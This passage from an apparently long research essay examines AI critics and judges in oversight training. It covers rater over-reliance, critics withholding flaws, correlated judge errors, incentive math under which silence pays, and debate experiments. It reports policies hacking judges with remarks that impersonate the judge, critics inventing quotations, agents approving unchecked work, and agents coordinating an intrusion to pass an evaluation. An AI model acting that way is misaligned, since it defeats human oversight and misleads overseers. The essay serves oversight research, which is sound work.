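Recchia and his co-authors also reanalysed a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), which had found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. If so, longer conversations should have helped. But on factual exam questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Participants did best on these questions when they didn't consult the model at all.

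This fits a simpler strategy, which is to answer the question if one knows the answer and otherwise go along with the model. If a person reliably knows half of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time on every question, the team is right on

$$0.5+0.5\times0.75=87.5\%$$

of them. The team beats the model by 12.5 points, yet the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone. If the questions get harder and the person knows only a tenth of the answers, the advantage shrinks to 2.5 points.

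The reanalysis can't show that participants used this strategy. Hard questions lead to long conversations and to wrong answers, which could produce the same pattern. The strategy also doesn't explain all of the original success. Bowman and colleagues also used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could seldom know those answers in advance, and conversation length had no clear relation to whether the outcome was correct.

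### Who overrules the AI, and what it costs them

People differ in how readily they overrule an AI. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures, which supposedly came from an AI, against tables from company reports and mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. They call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

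About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The workers who hadn't taken the survey performed like those with favourable attitudes, so a developer who recruits raters without asking about their attitudes will probably get people who tend to accept the AI's output.

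The set-up favoured sceptics because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If 90% of the figures had been right, the sceptics' extra rejections could have lowered their scores overall. The study also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows who accepted more wrong figures but not how many of those errors people would have made anyway. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, which suggests that many mistakes came from the difficulty of the task.

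Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The extra work made them accept the AI's figures more often, so they undercorrected more and overcorrected less than the other workers. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

The forms that assisted raters fill in also make some choices more work than others. When the critic's comments are already in the form, keeping one takes no work. More hallucinated flaws would probably get through if contractors had to justify every deletion, and fewer if they had to confirm each comment with a test. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another supply the correction, so that the first can reject a suggestion without creating more work for themselves.

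Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, in line with the DeepMind result. Showing workers three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make them more alert to later errors either, so planting a few bad critiques at the start of a session may not keep raters vigilant.

### Judging before seeing the critique

Having raters commit to a judgement before they see the AI's is a more promising remedy, which Tufano and colleagues also suggest for code review. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues list it as a remedy to test for AI oversight. Raters of code would record their findings and a rating before opening the critique. This should stop the acceptance model's $h_0$ from falling.

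Participants in *Confirmation bias* gave probabilities before they saw GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. But those first judgements were close to guesses, giving the correct answer an average probability of about 54%, judging by their log-odds. Participants did their research only after seeing GPT-4's answer. The study also had no group that skipped the initial judgement, so making one may have helped a little. A fairer test of initial judgements would let people do their research before making them.

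Raters who have already given a rating may also defend it. Someone who has just declared the file function safe has a reason to dismiss a warning about symbolic links, and confirmation bias would then make them rely too little on the critic. Effort is another obstacle, because the rater has to do a full unassisted review before the critic saves any work.

Developers could limit the cost by using this order for only a random sample of answers. Each answer in the sample would have one rating from before the critique and one from after, and specialists could establish which was right. That would show how often a critique turns a correct rating into a wrong one and how often it does the opposite. Comparisons between groups show only the difference between these two frequencies.

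### From checking facts to criticising code

These results don't carry over directly to raters with a code critic. In most of the experiments, the AI suggested an answer to the question people had to decide, whereas a critic mostly reports problems. Raters can therefore over-rely on a critic either by believing a flaw it invented or by assuming the code is sound because it reported nothing. To distinguish these two errors, an experiment would need sound and flawed programs, with true, false and missing reports, and a group that reviews the same programs without the critic.

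For code, a critic could give the rater only a failing input to run, without commenting on how serious the problem is. A failing input is usually more conclusive than a quotation from a website. This might work better than evidence did for factual sentences, but none of these studies tested it. Timing bugs are harder to demonstrate this way, and a critic allowed to report only what it can demonstrate would leave out many of them.

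When a critic reports no problems, it also gives raters no evidence that there are none. It could list the inputs it tried and the parts of the program it didn't examine, which would give raters a reason to check those parts. It is unclear whether they would, because the warnings had little effect in the DeepMind experiments.

Training on the ratings would favour answers on which raters follow a mistaken AI, a pressure that was absent from these studies. If this lowered the share of correct AI verdicts on difficult sentences from 60% to 30%, and raters behaved as they did in the DeepMind experiments, their accuracy would be about 57% with reasoning and verdicts, 64% without help and 69% with evidence alone.

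Based on those numbers, evidence is the much safer choice. But they apply only if the quotes remain as informative as before, and a policy in training could learn to make false claims that some web page seems to support.

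## Shared blind spots and collusion between policy and critic

A rater who weighs every comment correctly still gets no help with a flaw that the critic never mentions. The critic may be unable to detect the flaw, may detect it but be unable to explain it, or may detect it and withhold it. Only withholding is collusion, which here means that the critic omits or understates a flaw it can detect, to the policy's benefit. Collusion doesn't require a plan or an agreement between the two models.

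### Three reasons for a critic's silence

The file function can illustrate all three. Suppose the policy resolves links properly but then checks the path like this:

```python
    if os.path.commonprefix([root, full]) != root:
        raise PermissionError(path)
```

`commonprefix` compares characters, so `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes. A critic that treats `commonprefix` as comparing whole path components can't detect the bug.

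The version with `commonpath` has only the timing bug. A critic might score this function as probably flawed because it resembles insecure code the critic saw in training, but write only that "path handling may be unsafe". The critic has more or less detected the flaw but can't explain it, so the rater deletes the comment.

If the critic reliably reports the original `startswith` bug in code from other sources but comments only on a variable name when it reviews the policy's code, it is withholding the flaw.

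The rater learns nothing useful in any of these cases. Developers can tell them apart by giving the critic pairs of programs, one flawed and one repaired, and varying the conditions:

| Why the critic is silent | Can it pick out the flawed program? | Can it explain the flaw when rewarded for doing so? | Does its silence depend on whether the policy benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't detect the flaw | No | No | No |
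| It can't explain the flaw | Yes | No | No |
| It withholds the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A critic that withholds flaws might also pick the wrong program on purpose. To check for this, developers could train a copy of the critic by rewarding it for reporting a few known flaws. If the copy soon reports many other kinds of flaws, the original could probably already detect them.

A critic that reports a flaw in other people's code but not in its own isn't necessarily colluding. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own output. The 14 models tested, none specially trained in reasoning, had a "blind spot" of 64.5%: they corrected errors attributed to the user but missed identical ones in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models had the ability to correct their own errors but failed to use it,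 which is a simpler explanation than withholding. A cleaner test for collusion would be to train two critics from the same starting point, reward only one when the policy's answers score well, and compare their reports on identical code.

### Why a policy and its critic err together

Developers often build the critic from the same base model as the policy. Saunders and colleagues used one model for both jobs, and CriticGPT was a GPT-4 model that reviewed GPT-4's code. If the base model learned from many programs that misuse `commonprefix`, the policy writes the bug for the same reason that the critic overlooks it. Both keep most of what the base model learned, even after fine-tuning for different jobs. If raters also tend to miss the bug, it is a shared blind spot, and training on their ratings will make the bug more common.

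*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers from six models, including their own, without being told which model had written each one. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer, even after the analysis accounted for some models accepting more answers in general and some writing more convincing ones.

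Results in mathematics are less uniform. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, as one would expect from shared blind spots. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and better on its own, because some errors are hard to find regardless of which model made them.

Using a critic from another developer doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also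 between more accurate models in general.

These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the chance that both err. They matter because a critic that reaches a different wrong answer will still object to the policy's answer, though for a bad reason, while one that reaches the same wrong answer will approve it. For this reason, the models that Kim and colleagues used as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

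Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, removes this effect:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what it would be if they had the same accuracies but erred independently. Independent models score 0.

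Nine judges then marked free-text answers from dozens of models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could be because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

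In the same work, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. They compared 130 models, each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They worry that people will defer more to AI oversight just as the AI overseers' mistakes converge. The models they tested are now old, and a growing correlation doesn't by itself mean that more flaws get through. If two critics each miss 40% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, about 21% of flaws get past both. If two better critics each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6, only 6.4% get past both. But the second of the better critics catches only 36% of the flaws that the first one misses, compared with 48% for the weaker pair.

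### What a second critic adds

Suppose that each of two critics misses 40% of flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.4\times0.4=16\%$. If the second critic misses 80% of the flaws that the first one misses, both miss $0.4\times0.8=32\%$, so adding the second critic lowers the share of missed flaws only from 40% to 32%. More generally, if each critic misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their errors is $\phi$, both miss

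$$m^2+\phi\,m(1-m).$$

Researchers have measured this correlation for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

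$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2.$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. Even with more judges, a panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the value depends on the task and the models. Even with this lower correlation, in up to 28% of their comparisons one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the judges' shared errors.

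Applied to critics that each miss 40% of flaws, these correlations give:

| Correlation between the critics' errors | Both miss | Caught only by the second critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 24% |
| 0.21 (as in Hossain and colleagues) | 21% | 19% |
| 0.39 (as in Kohli) | 25% | 15% |
| 0.67 (the second misses 80% of what the first misses) | 32% | 8% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found still higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Surprising events inflate such figures by making every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

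Different types of judge may also share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for scoring text, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters whose scores were treated as correct.

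Kohli's results are somewhat reassuring about the human rater. The panel of models was much less accurate than independent judges would have been, and the items on which people disagreed explained at most about a third of the shortfall. The models therefore shared many mistakes on items that most people judged the same way, and a rater who still looks independently could catch such mistakes. But the task was to judge two sentences, which is much easier than finding a timing bug.

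An average correlation also hides what training can exploit. Suppose that half of the flaws are routine and half are obscure. Each critic misses 10% of the routine flaws and 70% of the obscure ones, independently within each group. Each then misses 40% overall, and both miss

$$0.5\times0.1^2+0.5\times0.7^2=25\%.$$

If training removes the routine flaws and leaves the obscure ones, 49% of the remaining flaws get past both critics. The two critics together are then less reliable than one was before training, though still better than a single critic, which would now miss 70%.

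The evidence on finding flaws in long texts is thinner. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude overlapped more in their findings than a review by Claude and one by another model. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest other model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between models. A weaker non-Claude reviewer did no better than Claude.

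Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's own reviews. The planted errors also weren't mistakes that Claude had made naturally, so they test whether two reviewers overlook the same things, but not whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it tends to make.

### A critic that knows what the policy knows

There is also a case for basing the critic on the policy's own model, because a different model may not understand the answer well enough. Saunders and colleagues expected their critic to "know" about any mistake that the policy "knows about", because the two were the same model. A separate critic that has never seen an unusual library cannot tell whether an answer uses it correctly.

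Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and submitted a final program. The share of programs that passed hidden tests was:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
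| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 programs and broke 6 when it reviewed its own drafts, but fixed only 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Opus's. Opus was the stronger programmer, so these results have more to do with the reviewer's ability relative to the writer's than with whether the two are different models. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 also could not identify errors in solutions by stronger models, and marked nearly everything as correct. The reviewers in the programming study rewrote the code themselves, and a human rater might have rejected some of the changes that broke a program.

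A model can find its own mistakes because a verifier can have advantages over a writer with identical weights. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several of these. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on a single claim, look up evidence for it, and follow checklists that people wrote after earlier failures. Running the function on `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, for example, exposes the `commonprefix` bug even if the model is wrong about how path functions work. The critic still has to come up with that test, and a different model or a human-written checklist could help it do so.

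Developers therefore have reason to combine critics, though a second model won't necessarily help. To choose critics, they could test several on answers from the current policy that contain flaws specialists have confirmed, and count how often all the critics miss the same kind of flaw. The specialists would need to find the flaws without the critics' help, or the test would leave out the flaws that all the critics miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend estimating judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples.

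### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model generates answers, discriminates good answers from bad ones, and criticises them. To put the three abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and measured the quality of the one they kept:

- For generating, they took an answer at random.
- For discriminating, they kept the answer that the model itself scored as less likely to contain a flaw.
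- For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and they kept the answer with the less serious valid critique. People judged the critiques of summaries, and a program judged those of the artificial tasks.

A random answer wins 50% of comparisons with another answer from the same model, and the better of two answers wins 75%. Suppose that discriminating raises the win rate to 65% and critiquing raises it only to 58%. The seven-point gap suggests that the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

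Both discriminating and critiquing beat random choice, except on tasks that the model couldn't do at all. Discriminating worked better for summaries and 3-SAT, the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, while critiquing worked better for adding six-digit numbers, answering reading comprehension questions and alphabetizing words. On summaries, the advantage of discriminating over critiquing did not shrink as models got larger.

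Critiquing has an advantage in this comparison over the model's own score for an answer, which no one checks. A model that vaguely suspects an error in a sum can guess which digit is wrong, and the person checking the critique will confirm or reject the guess. Saunders and colleagues consider this a real benefit of having a person in the loop, but it depends on the person checking correctly.

Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might have recognised the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be worse, so the gap on summaries doesn't prove that it detected specific flaws it couldn't describe. A cue like that helps a model choose between answers but gives a critic nothing legitimate to report. The same could be true of the critic that treats the file function as suspicious because it resembles insecure code.

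Asking for more critiques helps only up to a point. When people judged eight critiques of each summary instead of one, the choice of summary improved but still seemed worse than the choice based on the model's own score. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Choosing each summary's most helpful critique from more candidates helped, but results levelled off below what the model achieved by scoring the summaries directly.

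The policy can benefit from this gap. If the critic can't explain why a worse answer is worse, raters have no reason to prefer the better one, and the policy learns to produce answers that only look good. Developers could also show raters the critic's overall score, but raters in the DeepMind experiments followed that kind of unexplained verdict even when it was wrong.

Critiques can also reveal flaws that a score would miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Human labelers would mark the vulnerable code as fine, and so would a model trained to predict their labels. A critic might still propose the attack, and a person could then confirm that it works.

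Much of the more recent work compares generation only with verification. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes three cases that often go by the same name: recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, some computations are easier to check than to carry out, and models can prefer a stronger model's writing without being able to match it. The critic's judgments should be easiest to explain for computations, where it can point to a failed step, and hardest to explain for matters of style.

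*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes the need for an explanation in its definition of a critique. A critique consists of a claim and a "witness", such as a failing test, and is valid if a checker with a limited budget upholds the claim based on the witness. One type of claim is that the answer leaves out something needed to verify it. A critic that can't construct an attack on the file function could object that nothing guarantees the function opens the same file it checked. The rater can confirm this by reading the code, without reproducing the timing bug.

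### The argument that a critic will collude

The argument for expecting collusion has three premises:

1. The critic can recognise some of the policy's flaws.
2. Keeping silent about them raises the critic's reward, or at least doesn't lower it.
3. Training finds this behaviour and doesn't later remove it.

The first premise is plausible for many flaws. Critics already report a good share of them, and the work on discriminating and self-correction suggests models can recognise more than they report. But the flaws that survive training against a critic will include many that it can't detect, and these can survive without collusion.

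The second premise depends on how developers reward the critic. Sharing weights between the policy and the critic does not by itself create an incentive to withhold criticism. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs by having it imitate human-written answers and critiques, a procedure that did not reward silence. But shared weights allow training for one job to affect the other, so rewarding the policy for defending flawed code might make the critic more likely to accept such code.

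Sharing the reward is much more dangerous. Suppose that a share $w$ of the critic's reward comes from the policy's rating and the rest from its own reports. A report earns one point if the rater accepts it and loses one if the rater dismisses it. An accepted report also costs the policy one point. If the rater accepts a true report with probability $a$, silence pays when

$$w\,a>(1-w)(2a-1).$$

For an easily confirmed flaw with $a=0.8$, the critic gets more reward by staying silent only if the policy's rating makes up more than 43% of the critic's reward. For a flaw that is harder to explain, with $a=0.55$, the threshold is about 15%. If $a$ is below 0.5, the critic gets more reward by staying silent even when its reward doesn't depend on the policy's rating, because raters dismiss most of its true reports. Ordinary training can therefore teach a critic to leave out flaws it can detect. This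 helps the policy as much as collusion would, but developers would have to fix it by making the critic's reports easier to confirm, since separating the rewards would change nothing.

A critic rewarded for lowering the policy's score has no incentive to stay silent about flaws it can demonstrate. If the critic gains exactly what the policy loses, they can't both gain by cooperating. Real training may only approximate this. If developers also reward both models for something else, such as saving the rater time, both might again gain from a short critique of a flawed answer. Opposed rewards also encourage the critic to invent flaws that raters will believe.

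### What happens when agents check each other

The closest experimental evidence on incentives comes from AI agents that review each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a game from earlier research in which two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the other agent's complete log, but the logs are several times longer than the messages allow, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

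Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns an average of $10p$ points and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p>0.5$. The agents in this study got about 87% of their tasks right, so following the rule to reject work without the log earned them an average of 7.4 fewer points per verdict than accepting it. They followed the rule at first, but began to accept after being told repeatedly that their rejections were wrong. Both agents accepted without the log in 65% of rounds.

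Luo and colleagues show why punishing mistakes is a poor fix. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. Accepting without evidence still pays unless

$$\lambda\ge\frac{4p-2}{1-p},$$

which is about 11 when $p=0.87$ and grows without limit as the agents improve. They rewarded evidence instead. An agent without the log got 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After training on this reward, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of rounds, and they solved their own tasks about as well as before. When the researchers left out a separate reward for solving the tasks, performance on them declined, which shows that training a model as a reviewer can affect its other work.

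Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, but it differs from a critic withholding a flaw because the agents did not know of any flaw and the work they accepted was usually correct. The study does support the second premise, since it shows approval coming to earn more reward without anyone intending it. A critic rewarded for a correct overall verdict faces the same pressure. As the policy improves, the critic can expect more reward from approving work it can't check than from rejecting it, so it lets the remaining flaws through. Rewarding the critic for producing failing inputs or other evidence of flaws would avoid this, although it may not be able to produce such evidence for every flaw.

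### Would training remove the behaviour?

Collusion is easy to disrupt if developers sometimes know the right answer. With $a=0.8$ and 60% of the critic's reward coming from the policy's rating, the critic gains an average of 0.24 points by staying silent about a flaw. If developers planted 5% of the flaws, a penalty of more than 4.8 points for each planted flaw the critic omits means that silence lowers its average reward. This assumes that the critic can't distinguish planted flaws from natural ones. If it can, it may learn to report only the planted ones.

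Without such checks, nothing in training discourages the critic from staying silent about a flaw. Raters don't penalise an omission they don't notice, so a critic trained on their ratings gets the same reward for silence whether or not it detected the flaw. It is easier to change the critic's reward in advance. In the study by Luo and colleagues, agents trained to require evidence kept doing so when paired with an untrained agent that accepted everything, and when run for four more rounds than in training. This suggests that a critic trained with a suitable reward can keep checking even if its partner doesn't cooperate, at least when the partner isn't trained against it.

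There is very little direct evidence of collusion by trained critics. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues report a critic that withheld flaws to benefit the policy, but both groups trained critics to report flaws and gave them no share in the policy's reward, so their experiments give little reason to expect one. Luo and colleagues mention a case of AI agents working together against an evaluation. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to make the scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. But all of these agents were trying to pass the evaluation, and none was assigned to criticise the others.

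CriticGPT is the best-documented example of a trained critic that may have left out flaws it could detect. Reinforcement learning made it report fewer problems, but forcing it to comment on more passages made the same model's critiques more comprehensive, so it could detect at least some of the flaws it had left out. The likely cause is that contractors gave its critiques lower ratings when they included doubtful comments. Collusion with ChatGPT is a less likely cause because CriticGPT's reward did not depend on how well ChatGPT's answers scored.

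## What happens when answers are trained against a critic and a judge

Researchers can only learn how a critic affects a finished policy by training a policy with one, which McAleese and colleagues ruled out because of the cost. Training requires many verdicts. One small run described below involved 76,800 answers. Contractors spent a median of 50 minutes reviewing a program, with or without CriticGPT, and at that rate people would need 64,000 hours to rate that many answers. Researchers who have run the full loop therefore replaced the human rater with an AI model, called the judge, which is usually weaker than the policy.

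### Debate and opposed rewards

Most of these experiments use some form of debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents improve through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves.

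In the version closest to assisted rating, an answerer writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether it is right. If the answerer's reward is $r$, between 0 and 1, the critic's is $1-r$. This removes the incentive for collusion but also rewards the critic for getting correct answers rejected. The scheme therefore works only if true criticism persuades the judge more easily than false criticism does.

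*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an encouraging result from an early training experiment. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether a policy trained this way gives better answers of its own.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured exactly that. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The problems came from competition-style mathematics and had known answers, which the researchers used to measure progress but not to train the debaters. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and the judge the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The judge could solve about 66%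 of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each round of debate went like this:

1. The policy, as answerer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
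4. The answerer's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives $1-r$. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the answerer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Training in both roles updates the same model. The model's reasoning in each role is hidden from the judge and the opponent. For comparison, the researchers trained the policy against the judge without a critic and, separately, on whether its final answers were true.

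They measured the judge's discernment with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $u$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $v$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, a share $p$ are correct and the judge accepts a share $s$. The coefficient then equals

$$(u-v)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s(1-s)}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that guesses. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and that the judge accepts 630 of those and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the policy then learns a style that gets 690 correct and 270 wrong answers accepted, its average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, but the coefficient drops to 0.20 and not one more answer is right.

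Something like this happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the judge's discernment declined steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, discernment held for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
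| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the distance between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, and the unrounded figures give

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx45\%.$$

So the 45% represents a gain of about two percentage points. That percentage is sensitive to the upper figure, which comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were 75.9%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, the same two points would close 66% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

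The decline after the peak matters more in practice, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without known answers, so they can't stop training there. A policy trained against the judge alone would keep getting worse while its reward rose.

Without a critic, the answerer learned to trick the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the answerer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same hacking behaviours.

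The answerer learned more slowly in the two-player run, which complicates the comparison with training against the judge alone. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the answerer. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. It probably doesn't fully explain why accuracy held, because matches between earlier and later versions of the two players suggested that both had roughly stopped improving by 40% of the way through training, and accuracy still held after that. Training against the judge alone at the same reduced rate, for longer, would show how much the critic contributed.

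Other attempts to make the judge harder to exploit failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than asking about one at a time. This is a little worrying for ordinary RLHF, which relies on such comparisons, but the experiment was only preliminary. Breaking solutions into short numbered steps, which should have made them easier to check, lowered the peak and led to worse hacking later.

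### Weaker judges, misaligned prompts and truthful critics

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. A critic still helped, and letting the answerer reply to the critique helped more. With the reply, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a critic against the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

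The arguments got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem. The answerer's replies used bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge began to take mathematical details into account when it saw both sides, and the first answers improved. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that this behaviour is tolerable because developers deploy only the answerer's first turn. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible for one side whatever the truth, but the comparison assumes that the judge can recognise a bad argument.

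The researchers also told the answerer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the same peak as before, and the critic again slowed the decline in the judge's discernment. Early in training, the answerer sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end, it ignored the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because deception learned in training may be harder to remove than deception that comes only from a prompt.

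The same process can make a model stop following good instructions. The critic's default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late in training, the reward of $1-r$ had overridden those instructions. The critic rarely conceded anything and behaved just as it did under a prompt that told it to attack.

To test whether a critic could learn to tell the judge the truth when rewarded for it, the researchers froze the answerer and trained only the critic, using the known answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently detect many wrong answers without being able to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes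 were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. In either case, making a critic better at finding flaws would not by itself make a judge more likely to believe it.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The main result depends on the word limits. In pilot runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. They also note that the game's design favors the critic, which sees the solution before it writes, while the answerer has to prepare for any possible objection.

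Accuracy can collapse when the critic wins too often. This may be because nearly every answer then scores zero, which leaves almost nothing in training to distinguish right from wrong. Suppose each of the judge's eight votes accepts a correct answer with probability 2% and a wrong one with probability 1%. Then about 85% of correct answers and 92% of wrong ones get no accepting votes.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also apply to honest critiques. A critic can describe the timing bug in the file function in about 15 words: after the check, another process replaces the file with a link, and `open` follows it. An error that depends on six earlier steps of a proof may take more than 100 words to explain to a weaker judge. Training with a word limit could then favour errors that take long to explain, much as the acceptance model predicts for any flaw that a critic can't convey.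 Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and say that without restrictions on the players, training would probably lead them to hack the judge by default.

### A second team saw the critic exploit the judge

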